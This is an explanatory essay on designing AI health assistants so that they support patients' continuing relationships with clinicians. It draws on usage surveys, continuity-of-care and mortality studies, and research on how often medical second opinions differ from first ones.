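# Designing AI health assistants that reinforce rather than displace clinical relationships

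## AI health assistants and the three-party consultation

An AI health assistant is a conversational AI system that answers people's questions about their own health. It may be a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, or a product made only for health. People use one to understand a blood test, look up a symptom, go over what a doctor told them, or decide whether to see a doctor. Many of them have a clinical relationship, meaning a continuing relationship with a clinician who knows them and is responsible for their care. That relationship has benefits of its own, and an assistant can strengthen or weaken it.

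AI can both support and displace clinical visits for the same person. PBS spoke to Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She used AI to better understand her lab results after a visit to an endocrinologist. She also regularly asks ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot whether a complaint warrants time off for an appointment or can just be monitored. Reading up on her results may make her next visit more useful. Asking whether to go may spare her an unnecessary appointment, but it may also lead her to skip one she needs.

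### The products in late 2026

The best-known product is Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began rolling out to free and paying US users aged 18 and over on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can link ChatGPT to Apple Health, records from US hospital systems, the primary-care chain One Medical and the blood-testing company Function Health. OpenAI executives said at a briefing that the hospital link works with the record systems of Epic and Oracle Health (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

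OpenAI's first design, announced in January, gave health a separate space inside ChatGPT, but early testers had more than 70% of their health conversations in the ordinary chat. The company concluded that people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives. The July version can therefore draw on linked data in any conversation, and by default it asks permission each time. A user can now ask about a medicine while planning a week's meals, so the rules for handling that question cannot depend on the user having opened a health tab.

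OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from January, says the product is "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The July announcement repeats this in almost the same words and encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. These are statements of intent, but the qualities OpenAI lists for its physician-written evaluations are accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and appropriate escalation. Only escalation bears directly on whether the user talks to a clinician, and none of the qualities concerns how that conversation goes.

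Other companies offer similar products. Medical Economics (2026) groups Amazon Health AI with OpenAI's product as personal tools marketed to interpret lab results, explain diagnoses and help patients prepare for visits. Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, also discuss Fitbit's health coach, which runs on Google's Gemini and entered public preview in October 2025 for some US subscribers. They argue that, unlike a chatbot that answers one isolated question, such products can build an ongoing interpretation of someone's health, with priorities and suggested next steps, before any professional has looked at it. Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, reported in September on newer tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records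 themselves.

### What an assistant has to go on

An assistant may have only what the user types. Jordan Dale, Houston Methodist's chief medical information officer, says in an interview that AI gives poor answers when patients leave out context (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). Patients rarely do this on purpose. Someone who asks about dizziness without mentioning a water tablet may not know that the two could be connected.

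KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Users who link an account can also share their medications, lab results, recent visits, sleep and activity. The law has helped make this sharing possible. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) points to the 21st Century Cures Act, which requires that US patients have free electronic access to their health information.

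A linked record is often incomplete, even though it looks complete. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and asks users to correct such entries and add missing information, such as family history. An assistant that relies on the list without checking it may attribute a symptom to a drug the user stopped taking months ago.

An AI health assistant misses much of what a clinician learns in a consultation. It cannot press on an abdomen or watch someone walk in from the waiting room, and at best it has the line or two that the clinician wrote down afterwards. It did not hear the conversation, in which the patient may have said she would put up with any side effect except drowsiness. It also often lacks the reasons for the advice, since a note may record the drug the doctor chose but not the one he considered and ruled out. *A “Third Wheel”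 Effect in Health Decision Making Involving Artificial Entities* (Triberti, Durosini and Pravettoni, 2020) raises a related difficulty, which is that a vague malaise the patient can hardly describe is hard to turn into data, whoever enters it.

The gap may narrow. In January OpenAI bought Torch, a startup whose product brings together lab results, medications and recordings of doctor visits. A recording would include what people said, but not the reasons a doctor didn't say.

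The clinician also learns what the assistant said mainly through what the patient brings in, which is why Xie and colleagues draw the link between clinician and assistant as a dotted line. When the two appear to disagree, the patient has usually retold the assistant's advice to the clinician, the clinician's advice to the assistant, or both.

### How many people use them

Usage figures differ largely because surveys ask different people different questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% of all adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, show that 51% of adults use chatbots for any purpose, and Pew asked only this group the health questions. The 34% of all adults is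 therefore about two-thirds of chatbot users, and a careless headline writer could use either figure.

Other surveys of all US adults found similar rates. KFF's spring poll found that 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year, and a later poll, which KFF (2026) published in June, found that 29% use chatbots for health information at least monthly. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports one in four, from a survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Roughly three in ten is a fair summary for 2026. Far fewer people turn to AI first. When YouGov asked for people's first source of health information, 11% of millennials and 5% of baby boomers and older adults named AI.

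OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January. This is a worldwide count of one company's users rather than a share of a defined population, and it includes people who ask about building a healthier routine.

The denominator matters most for the findings that bear on clinicians. In the table, "about" marks a conversion from the published percentages.

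| Finding (US) | Share of AI health users | Share of all adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor | about 44% | 15% | Kikuchi and colleagues |
| Find the information extremely or very helpful | 47% | about 16% | Kikuchi and colleagues |
| Have uploaded personal medical information | 41% | 13% | KFF |
| Followed up with a clinician after asking AI about physical health | 58% of those who asked about physical health | about 17% | KFF |
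| Did not see a provider they would otherwise have seen, because of AI advice | 14% of users in the past 30 days | not convertible | West Health |

For most people, AI supplements professional care. In KFF's spring poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. But 18% of AI health users said a major reason they used AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, a share that rose to 38% among users under 30. Of all AI health users, 19% cited the cost of seeing someone. Some of these users have no clinical relationship to strengthen yet, and the most an assistant can do is help them start one.

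### The three-party consultation

In November 2025 *The BMJ* began a series on what it called triadic care, or, more plainly, three-party consultation, which BMJ Group described as clinicians, patients and AI jointly shaping the clinical encounter. Both patients and clinicians bring AI into the consultation. In *When AI is in the room* (2025), Navarro, a GP by training and lead author of the first article in the series, mentions patients who pull up a chatbot's analysis of their symptoms, doctors who check drug interactions with AI, and "scribe" software that listens to the consultation and writes the notes.

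Navarro argues that consulting a chatbot differs from the old problem of "Dr Google" because doctor and patient can open and check the links a search returns, but neither can trace how a chatbot reached its finished piece of reasoning. He adds that only 19% of users cross-check what a chatbot tells them. The doctor's job therefore shifts from knowing the answer towards helping the patient interpret one. He advises doctors to bring AI use into the open by asking whether the patient has looked anything up and then going through it together, with doctor and patient keeping responsibility for the decision. Many chatbots now cite web pages, which weakens the contrast with search, but the links do not show how the system weighed them.

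Some British general practitioners have replied that the consultation never had just two parties. A patient brings the views of a spouse or a trusted friend, and a doctor brings those of old teachers and colleagues. When desktop computers spread through general practice in the early 1990s, doctors also thought of them as a third person in the room, and the web then let patients look up their own diagnoses. On this view, AI changes the doctor's place in an arrangement that was already complicated. Campos and colleagues lend this some support, writing that as many as half of Americans look for health information online and that there is no evidence this has harmed health outcomes or relations with clinicians.

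The critics seem right about the history, which is useful to designers because it shows that a third party can add weight to one side, calm a disagreement, or become a rival to one of the two people. A brother-in-law is available late at night but has not read the lab results, and the computer on the doctor's desk held the record but did not answer the patient's questions. A linked assistant is new in having the record and being able to answer questions late at night, and 42% of recent users in West Health's survey gave wanting help outside normal business hours as a reason for using one. How much this changes consultations is still unclear. Xie and colleagues, who use the triadic model themselves, present the shift as an emerging concern for governance, not as an established research finding.

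A version of this worry predates chatbots. In 2020 Triberti and colleagues, psychologists in Milan, warned of a "third wheel" effect, named after the idiom for an unwanted companion on a couple's date. They were mainly concerned with AI that doctors would consult, and they predicted three problems. Decisions might be delayed while the doctor worked out what the AI recommended and explained it. Doctors might force a patient's complaint into categories the software accepts, so that the patient stops mentioning doubts and feelings. They called this "confusion of the tongues". And patients who heard one account from the doctor and another from the AI might no longer know who had authority. Triberti and colleagues acknowledged that research could not yet settle whether these predictions were right.

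In one of their examples, which is still relevant, an AI tells a patient to stop taking a medication because a wearable device has detected side effects, and the patient struggles to reach the doctor to ask whether that is right.

### Reinforcing and displacing

In a similar case, a GP has started a woman on ramipril, a common blood pressure tablet. Three weeks later she has a dry cough, and late one evening she asks an assistant whether the tablet is causing it.

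Suppose an AI health assistant tells a woman taking ramipril that a dry cough is a well-known side effect and usually clears up once people stop the drug. It then covers salt, exercise and weight, and recommends that she consult her doctor with any concerns. Every sentence is correct, but she stops the tablets and tells nobody. Her record still lists ramipril, so when the surgery next takes her blood pressure, the GP sees a high reading in a patient on treatment and may well raise the dose of a drug she is not taking.

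Now suppose the assistant gives the same fact about coughs but adds that other blood pressure tablets rarely cause one, so the surgery can probably offer her a swap. It advises her to keep taking the ramipril until she has spoken to them, but to stop and call an ambulance if her face, lips or tongue swell. It says that the GP may have chosen ramipril for a reason she didn't mention, such as her kidneys. It also gives her two sentences for the phone, one saying when she started the tablet and when the cough began, and one asking whether another would suit her. She rings in the morning and is given a different tablet after a short call.

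Both answers gave the same pharmacology and the same advice to talk to a doctor, but only one left her with a reason to ring and something to say. That answer led to the phone call and reinforced the clinical relationship, meaning it made useful contact with the clinician more likely or better. The other led her to stop without telling her doctor. It displaced the relationship by taking the place of contact that would have helped her.

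Because the definition covers only care that "would have helped", an assistant that keeps someone with an ordinary cold out of the waiting room has displaced nothing. Campos and colleagues describe a harder case, involving Hugo Campos's elderly father, who had a severe itchy rash and faced a wait of months for a dermatologist. Campos gave several chatbots his father's records and photographs, checked their suggestions by searching online and emailing medical professionals, and drew up a treatment plan. The rash improved markedly within ten days. The plan came largely from the chatbots, but clinicians contributed to it and the dermatology appointment remained booked. It is hard to call that displacement, though this is a single success reported by the person who achieved it. By contrast, Fierce Healthcare reports that a man in Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's recommendations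 delayed his care for a life-threatening clot in the lung. Asked about the suit, OpenAI vice-president Ashley Alexander said that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how often AI health assistants reinforce or displace clinical relationships. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, West Health found that 46% felt more confident talking to a provider or asking questions. This suggests reinforcement, although feeling more confident doesn't necessarily lead to a better conversation. The 14% who skipped a visit are the closest measure of displacement. West Health projects this share to roughly 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users it reports would be about 9 million, so the percentage is more reliable. The 14% also includes both people who needed the visit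 and people who did not, and the survey data can't separate them.

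## What a continuing relationship with a clinician does for patients

When the woman with the cough rang her surgery, she reached people who had her record and a GP who might remember why ramipril was chosen. Researchers call this link between one contact and the next continuity of care. *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* explains that Haggerty and colleagues, whose 2003 account is the most widely used, defined continuity as the degree to which patients experience separate healthcare events as coherent, connected and suited to their medical needs and circumstances. They distinguished continuity of information, of management and of the relationship. An AI health assistant can help with the information and the management plan, but has no obvious way to supply the relationship.

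### Three kinds of continuity

When an elderly woman goes home from hospital with heart failure, her care can be continuous in three ways. Informational continuity means her GP has the discharge letter and the new list of medicines, and uses them. Management continuity means the GP and the hospital clinic follow one plan, so the clinic doesn't raise the dose of her water tablet in the week the GP lowers it. Relational continuity means she sees a GP who already knows her and knows, for instance, that she never admits to being breathless. Researchers who measure "continuity of care" without saying which kind usually mean relational continuity, or at least seeing the same clinician or small team over time.

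A linked assistant can keep records of a patient's medicines and test results together and show them to a clinician who has never met her. But Richards (2009) points out in *We must defend personal continuity in primary care* that informational continuity also includes what clinicians remember. A linked record doesn't contain those memories.

An assistant can help with a patient's management plan by reminding her about a blood test, noticing that the GP and the clinic have told her to take different doses, and asking whether anyone has phoned with the result. It should not decide the dose itself, because then neither the GP nor the clinic would know what she was taking.

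A continuing relationship with a clinician is harder to replace than familiarity alone because it also involves responsibility. Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, cite the family physician Ian McWhinney, who described continuity as an implicit contract in which the GP takes personal responsibility for the patient's medical needs. An AI assistant may remember the names of a patient's grandchildren, but it doesn't order blood tests or take responsibility for the outcome.

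According to *Investigating the impact of primary care networks on continuity of care*, an English interview study, earlier research suggests that relational continuity makes it easier to share information and coordinate care, and that the trust it creates can help patients disclose health problems. Assigning someone a doctor isn't enough to produce this continuity. Sandvik and colleagues describe a 2014 English scheme that gave patients aged 75 and over a named GP. After two years, personal continuity had not improved and acute hospital admissions had not fallen.

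### Continuity and mortality

*Continuity of care with doctors* (Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic review of whether patients with more continuity of care die less often. It covered 22 studies from nine countries. In 18 of these, patients with more continuity had significantly lower mortality, and three found no association. The remaining study linked continuity with more deaths when it was measured by counts of visits from insurance claims, but with fewer when it was measured by patients' own reports. Most of the effects were small, and the reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate because some studies measured continuity over a weekend in hospital and others over as long as 17 years.

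In the largest study, which came later, Sandvik and colleagues grouped 4,552,978 Norwegians by how long they had been on the same GP's list at the start of 2018, then counted deaths, acute admissions and use of out-of-hours care during that year. The odds in the table compare each group with patients in their first year with a GP. They are adjusted for the patient's age, sex, education, country of birth, recent illness, place of residence and number of GP visits, and for several characteristics of the GP.

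| Years with the same GP | Average age | Died in 2018 | Odds of dying | Odds of an acute admission | Odds of using out-of-hours care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 37 | 0.8% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4–5 | 38 | 0.8% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6–10 | 40 | 0.8% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 11–15 | 39 | 0.7% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| More than 15 | 56 | 1.4% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

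The last row is the source of the often repeated claim that keeping a GP for more than 15 years cuts the risk of death by 25%. In the raw figures, these patients were twice as likely to die as those in their first year with a GP, largely because they were 21 years older on average. The advantage appears only after adjustment, which is normal in this kind of research but means the result depends on how well the adjustment captures people's health. The illness score used hospital and specialist diagnoses and left out psychiatric conditions.

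Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady fall in odds with each added period indicates a causal effect. But I'd expect the same pattern if people with settled lives stayed with their doctors longer and lived longer.

*Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of GPs and ordinary primary-care populations and concluded, with moderate certainty, that higher continuity probably reduces premature mortality by 10–15%. The estimate draws on four studies with 5.6 million participants, but about 94% of the participants were in two Norwegian studies: the one by Sandvik and colleagues, and a study of older patients, *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality* (Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad, 2021). Hetlevik and colleagues argue that the usual way of measuring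 continuity may overestimate its association with mortality.

### When the doctor leaves

Patients keep or change doctors for reasons that may also affect their survival. Norwegians are allowed to switch GP twice a year, and *What happens to patients when their GP retires or relocates?* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2024) suggests that people with several health problems may switch more often because they feel a doctor has not examined them properly. Illness would then cause both the short relationship and the early death. Illness can also make continuity look harmful, since a worried doctor may see a dying patient more often. Results also depend on how continuity is defined. *Mortality and continuity of care* (Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues, 2018) found that among 51,717 Austrians taking diabetes drugs, high continuity across all doctors was associated with higher mortality, while GP continuity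 had no association with mortality.

A randomised trial would show whether continuity itself benefits patients, but researchers cannot assign people to fifteen years with one doctor. Pereira Gray and colleagues knew of three completed trials of continuity, none of which tested an existing relationship, lasted longer than a year or measured mortality. Researchers have therefore studied patients whose doctor retired or moved away, since these departures usually have nothing to do with the patient's health.

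*The value of relationships in healthcare* (Sabety, 2023) found that after patients in the United States lost a long-standing primary care doctor, their mortality rose by 4%, emergency department visits by 4% and hospital admissions by 3%. The harm grew with the length of the relationship, which Sabety takes as a sign that the old doctor had information that did not pass to anyone else. Some of the harm may come from lost access. A related study, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, followed 170,000 Medicare patients whose doctor had left and found that they made 18% fewer primary care visits and 6% more specialist visits over the following year.

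A study in Norway, where patients have a right to a regular GP, found a different result. In *General practitioners retiring or relocating and its association with healthcare use*, Vinjerui, Asheim and colleagues (2024) followed 1,165,295 patients of 1,047 GPs who retired or moved. Acute hospital contacts rose by 5%, or 13 per 1,000 patients, mainly in the first year. Mortality did not change over five years. If the odds in the table were purely the effect of the relationship, the odds of dying would be about a third higher for a patient who lost a GP of more than 15 years and started with a new one. Many of these patients had known their GP for less time than that, and some benefits, such as well-controlled blood pressure, would continue after the GP left. Even so, a large effect should have caused some detectable rise in mortality.

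In *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague*, Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees (2025) studied 21,737 Swedish patients whose GP left the practice after handling about three-quarters of their GP visits. They compared these patients with patients at other practices, and with patients at the same practice who had never seen that doctor. Losing the doctor had a negligible effect on how much care patients used. The small changes, such as more visits to nurses, came mostly from the practice being short of a GP. The study did not measure deaths, but it suggests that a practice with shared records and familiar colleagues can make up for much of the loss.

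Together, these studies make a modest benefit plausible and a 25% reduction in mortality unlikely. Much seems to depend on who takes over when the doctor leaves.

### How a relationship could improve health

A doctor who sees someone repeatedly learns things that are hard to write down. Sandvik and colleagues cite a survey of 133 Norwegian GPs which found that getting to know a patient well took at least a year, and often five. Such a doctor can compare how the patient looks today with how she normally looks. *The Value of Specific Knowledge* (Schwab, 2023) offers some evidence that this knowledge matters, from US military clinics where deployments took doctors away more or less at random. Costs rose by 3–5%, mainly through specialist care, and especially in areas of medicine with high uncertainty, where knowing the patient should help most.

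Pereira Gray and colleagues suggest that patients also disclose more to a doctor they find responsive, which lets the doctor tailor the treatment. Building that relationship takes time. In one study that Engström and colleagues cite, patients needed eight consultations with the same GP before they had an even chance of calling the relationship deep. A patient may tell an assistant on the first evening that she has been skipping her tablets, but this helps her treatment only if the assistant gets her to tell the GP as well.

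Trust may make patients more willing to take their medicines, but the evidence is mixed. *Effects of continuity of care on health outcomes among patients with diabetes*, a review that also covers high blood pressure, found that continuity was strongly associated with lower mortality but had hardly any effect on various health indicators. If patients lived longer because they took their medicines more reliably, some of those indicators should have improved.

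GPs also feel more responsible for patients they know, which matters most for follow-up. If an assistant persuades the woman on ramipril that her blood test can wait, the GP who asked her to come back for it may notice that she hasn't and wonder why, but a doctor who has never met her probably won't.

### Relationships that should change or end

In *Continuity of care matters*, Guthrie argues that continuity is often of little immediate concern to young, healthy people with minor problems, but is more important in serious or chronic illness. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* found that Norwegians with the lung disease COPD who rarely saw their own GP about it had a 47% higher risk of dying within two years than those who usually did. The study is observational, but the difference is large enough that an assistant should be more careful with a COPD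 patient's relationship with their GP than with that of a student who has a sore throat. Some people have no regular doctor, including about 188,000 Norwegians in July 2024.

A doctor who knows a patient well can also miss disease. Aarhus University's *Getting a new physician could be good for your health* describes a study of 877,547 Danes whose doctor had closed or sold a practice. After the change, patients were 30–60% more likely to start medicines for type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, which amounts to 25–100 extra patients for every 10,000 changes of doctor. The researchers think the new doctors noticed changes that the old ones had stopped seeing. They do not recommend switching doctors on this evidence, because they studied only changes that patients had not chosen.

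A new doctor needs time to find undiagnosed conditions, however. In *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization*, Monsees and Westphal (2025) found that diagnoses of diabetes, heart failure and other chronic conditions fell in Germany after a GP resigned. Patients found a new GP within about three or four months on average, but that GP had more patients and ordered fewer tests. The timing of the change also matters. Freget found a small to medium-sized adverse effect on birth outcomes when Danish practices closed during a pregnancy.

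Some doctors are better than others. Fadlon and Van Parys (2020), in *Primary Care Physician Practice Styles and Patient Care*, found that US primary care doctors have large effects on the quality of care their patients receive, and that moving to a better one could significantly affect long-run health. Averages across millions of patients don't show the people whose doctor dismissed a symptom or got the diagnosis wrong. If a woman has told her GP three times about tightness in her chest when she climbs stairs, and each time the GP has blamed stress without examining her, the mortality studies don't justify an assistant sending her back to the same GP to say the same thing.

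Assistants should protect contact in which a clinician learns something that matters, examines the patient, changes the plan or takes responsibility for the next step. The named doctor is often the best person for this, having known the patient for several years, so an assistant can reasonably suggest that doctor first. It should suggest someone else when the doctor has left, can't be reached in time or has repeatedly failed to take a problem seriously. The woman with the tight chest needs a prompt assessment by another clinician, who should hear when the tightness began, what brings it on and what her GP has already ruled out. An assistant can help her put that history together so that less of the knowledge built up in the old relationship is lost.

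## What second opinions from human doctors have shown

A second opinion is a fresh assessment of a diagnosis or treatment by someone other than the first doctor. A person who asks an AI health assistant whether a doctor's advice is right wants something similar. Researchers have often counted how frequently second opinions differ from first ones, but they have much less often checked which doctor was right.

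### Why patients ask for one

People seek second opinions more often for reassurance or expert guidance than because they distrust their doctor. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications about cancer patients. Depending on the survey, 49–81% of patients wanted confirmation or reassurance about the diagnosis or treatment plan, and 46–70% wanted an expert's guidance or "the best doctor". Only 10–24% gave dissatisfaction with the first doctor, or a lack of trust, as a reason.

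Complaints about the first consultation can be more common outside cancer care. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 33 studies, found that between 19% and 51% of patients were unhappy with how the first doctor had communicated. At one neurology clinic, 59% hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. Among eye patients, 41% sought a second opinion because the first doctor had said no treatment was possible or the outlook was poor.

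Patients also tend to expect more disagreement than they get. In *Reducing uncertainty*, Lehmann, Smets and colleagues followed 70 Dutch cancer patients before and after a second opinion. About 66% had expected a different opinion, but 90% received advice similar to the first. Their uncertainty fell afterwards, but their anxiety did not fall significantly. The referring oncologists guessed most of the patients' motives correctly, but most did not realise their patients wanted more information.

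An assistant that treats "Is my doctor right?" as a request to look for mistakes will therefore misunderstand many of its users. A man who has just heard that he needs chemotherapy may only want a clear explanation of why his oncologist chose this drug over another.

Far more people would like a second opinion than get one. Jahanzeb cites Japanese research in which 79% of hospital patients said they were willing to seek one for a cancer diagnosis, but only 1.6% of more than 2.6 million cancer patients did. Shock, lack of time and fear of harming the relationship with the doctor discourage people, and patients with insurance or higher incomes are generally more likely to get one. An AI assistant removes several of these barriers because a user can ask it without paying for an appointment or telling her doctor, but a doctor who isn't told doesn't learn that she has doubts.

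### How often the advice changes

In *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*, Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015) examined 6,791 second opinions from a US programme that was free to employees. Staff asked each patient why they wanted a second opinion and collected their complete medical records. Doctors then summarised the case, identified the important open questions, and sent the case to a specialist for an independent assessment. The patient received the specialist's assessment to discuss with their own doctor.

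The specialists recommended a change in diagnosis for 14.8% of patients and a change in treatment for 37.4%, including 10.6% for whom they recommended both. Physicians estimated that the second opinion had a moderate or major clinical impact on diagnosis in about 21% of cases and on treatment in about 31%. Of the 2,683 patients who answered a survey, 95% were satisfied but only 61% planned to follow the recommendations. Satisfaction appears to be a poor measure of whether a second opinion changes care, because a patient can value the specialist's explanation and still follow the first doctor's advice.

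*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), a study at the Mayo Clinic, compared the referral diagnosis with the final diagnosis for 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had sent to the hospital in 2009 and 2010. It reports that the two diagnoses were the same for 36 patients (12%), the final diagnosis was more precise for 188 (66%), and it was distinctly different for 62 (21%).

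Mayo Clinic announced in a press release that as many as 88% of patients receive a new or refined diagnosis, and it treated the rate of mismatch between the two diagnoses as the rate of diagnostic error. Most of the 88% were refinements, however. If a GP refers someone with "swollen joints, cause unclear" and a specialist diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis, the referral has served its purpose and the GP has not made a mistake. The more interesting figure is the 21% who received a new diagnosis, though clinicians had chosen to refer these patients too, often because the problem was hard to diagnose.

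Patients with vague symptoms often leave a second opinion without a diagnosis. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, reviewed the records of 173 patients at a university hospital in Utrecht. Most had come about fatigue or abdominal pain, and 85% had no diagnosis when they arrived. The Utrecht doctors made a new diagnosis in 13% of patients and started or changed treatment in 56%. The main complaint improved or went away in 28%, although the records did not show the outcome for another 34%.

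Only 26 of the 173 patients arrived with a diagnosis, and the Utrecht doctors changed it for two of them. The other 21 new diagnoses went to patients who had arrived without one. A new treatment didn't necessarily mean that the first doctor had missed something serious, since 28% of the patients who received new treatment were given vitamins or iron.

Cancer specialists have looked more closely at whether a change would help the patient. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) studied 120 people who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York with a new diagnosis or a suspicious result, 30 for each of four cancers: colorectal, head and neck, lung, and myeloma. For each cancer, two specialists read the records and judged how the second opinion would be expected to affect a typical patient in that position.

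The reviewers expected the second opinion to benefit 42 patients, harm two and make no difference to the health of the remaining 76. The benefit usually came from less treatment. Among the 42, the second opinion removed or reduced surgery in 21 cases and added or extended it in six, and nine patients moved from treatment to observation. The reviewers expected all 42 to have fewer complications or side effects, in the short or long term, but only 11 to have a better prognosis.

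One of the two harms came purely from waiting. The second opinion left the treatment plan unchanged, but the patient's tumour bled during the delay, and they needed a transfusion. An assistant that encourages someone to get another opinion should tell them how long they can safely wait.

### What the headline percentages count

Greenfield and colleagues report in the abstract of their review that discrepancies between first and second opinions had a potential major impact on patient outcomes "in up to 58% of ...". That figure is a share of discrepancies, so it does not mean that more than half of patients received seriously wrong advice. It comes from a single lung cancer study, in which second opinions differed from first ones on 9% of diagnoses, 13% of cancer stages and 37% of treatment recommendations. The researchers counted 91 discrepancies and rated 53 of them (58%) as having a potential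 major impact on survival, illness or quality of life.

The study had 188 patients, and 53 out of 188 is 28%, the share of cases Jahanzeb gives for the same study. A product team that wanted to tell users how often a second opinion matters could double its figure by choosing the higher percentage. Both percentages also describe only potential effects, because the researchers rated what a discrepancy could do to a patient, not what it did.

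Jahanzeb's highest figure, changes in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cases, also calls for caution. It is the top of a range that starts at 12% in one earlier review and at about 5% across the individual analyses. Jahanzeb's review was not systematic and did not combine the results statistically, and according to the review, the reported rates vary too much to support firm conclusions.

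Greenfield and colleagues describe how weak the underlying studies are. All 33 were observational and none had control patients. Thirty were cross-sectional, looking at patients at one point in time, and only 11 adjusted for other factors that could explain the results. None examined unintended consequences of second opinions, such as delay, and the reviewers found no studies of cost-effectiveness. In an earlier systematic review, *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* (2014), Payne, Singh and colleagues concluded that a second opinion typically confirms the first. They also found that researchers generally had not followed patients long enough to learn whether the second opinion was accurate.

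### Why a discrepancy is not an error

A discrepancy is a difference between the first and second opinion. Researchers would need to know the right answer in each case to turn a discrepancy rate into an error rate, and in these studies they mostly didn't. They would also need patients who resemble the population they want an error rate for.

Patients who get second opinions are unusual in different ways. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* covers 485 Brazilians whose doctors had recommended spinal surgery and whose insurer advised them to get a second opinion. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* describes people who contacted the programme themselves, 88% of them about a knee, hip, shoulder or spine. Results can vary almost without limit depending on the patients, the medical questions and the definition of agreement.

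| Patients and question | Second opinion agreed with the first | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch cancer patients, medical advice | 90% | Lehmann and colleagues |
| Surgical cancer patients, advice identical | 68% | Greenfield and colleagues |
| Eye hospital patients, need for surgery | 68% | Greenfield and colleagues |
| Employees in the US programme, diagnosis confirmed | 57% | Meyer and colleagues |
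| Brazilians advised to have spinal surgery, diagnosis | 40% | *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* |
| Mostly joint and back patients in Germany, treatment | about 33% | *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* |
| Referrals to the Mayo Clinic, diagnosis the same | 12% | *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* |

The rates of 10% in the Netherlands and 67% in Germany don't measure how often doctors in those countries are wrong. For the same reason, none of these rates can be used to estimate how likely a user's GP is to be wrong about an ordinary sore throat. An assistant would need that estimate, among others, to judge how much weight to give its own disagreement with the GP.

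The second opinion is not always better than the first, either. Jahanzeb cites a US survey of men with prostate cancer and their urologists, in which recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, including for low-risk disease. Some of these men may have benefited, but others may have moved from a reasonable plan to an operation they did not need. The Memorial Sloan Kettering reviewers were judging their own hospital's advice. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because doctors at one institution practise in the same way.

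Even when the second plan is better, the first may have been acceptable. Of the 42 Memorial Sloan Kettering patients expected to benefit from the second opinion, only five had received a first recommendation that departed from guidelines and was unhelpful or potentially harmful. For the other 37, specialists improved on a plan most doctors would have considered sound. An assistant that told all 42 patients "your doctor got this wrong" would have been unfair to most of the doctors and given the patients a poor reason to distrust them.

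Measuring error requires a standard outside the two opinions. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared pathologists' readings of skin biopsies with a consensus diagnosis. On a single reading, general pathologists misclassified 66% of thin invasive melanomas, compared with 44% for pathologists with specialist training or certification in skin pathology. Specialist training helped, but a specialist who disagreed with a generalist could still easily be wrong. The consensus diagnosis was also only the agreed view of experts.

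Later tests sometimes show which opinion was right. In a breast imaging study that Jahanzeb describes, women without a cancer diagnosis sent their scans for a second reading, which differed from the first for 47% of lesions. The first reading had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed after the second. So some disagreements are dangerous mistakes rather than matters of taste, and second opinions do catch them.

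A second doctor also usually has more information than the first. In Utrecht, 89% of the patients who had standard blood tests had already had them, and doctors repeated 23–33% of most types of scan and of endoscopies and tissue tests. Repeated blood tests produced useful information in 23% of cases, often because the second set included vitamin or iron tests missing from the first. The illness also had time to develop. A median of 97 days passed between the last visit to the earlier doctor and the first visit in Utrecht, and patients who got a diagnosis waited a median of 64 more days for it. By then, a disease that the first doctor could not have detected may be obvious, which can make the second doctor seem more skilled.

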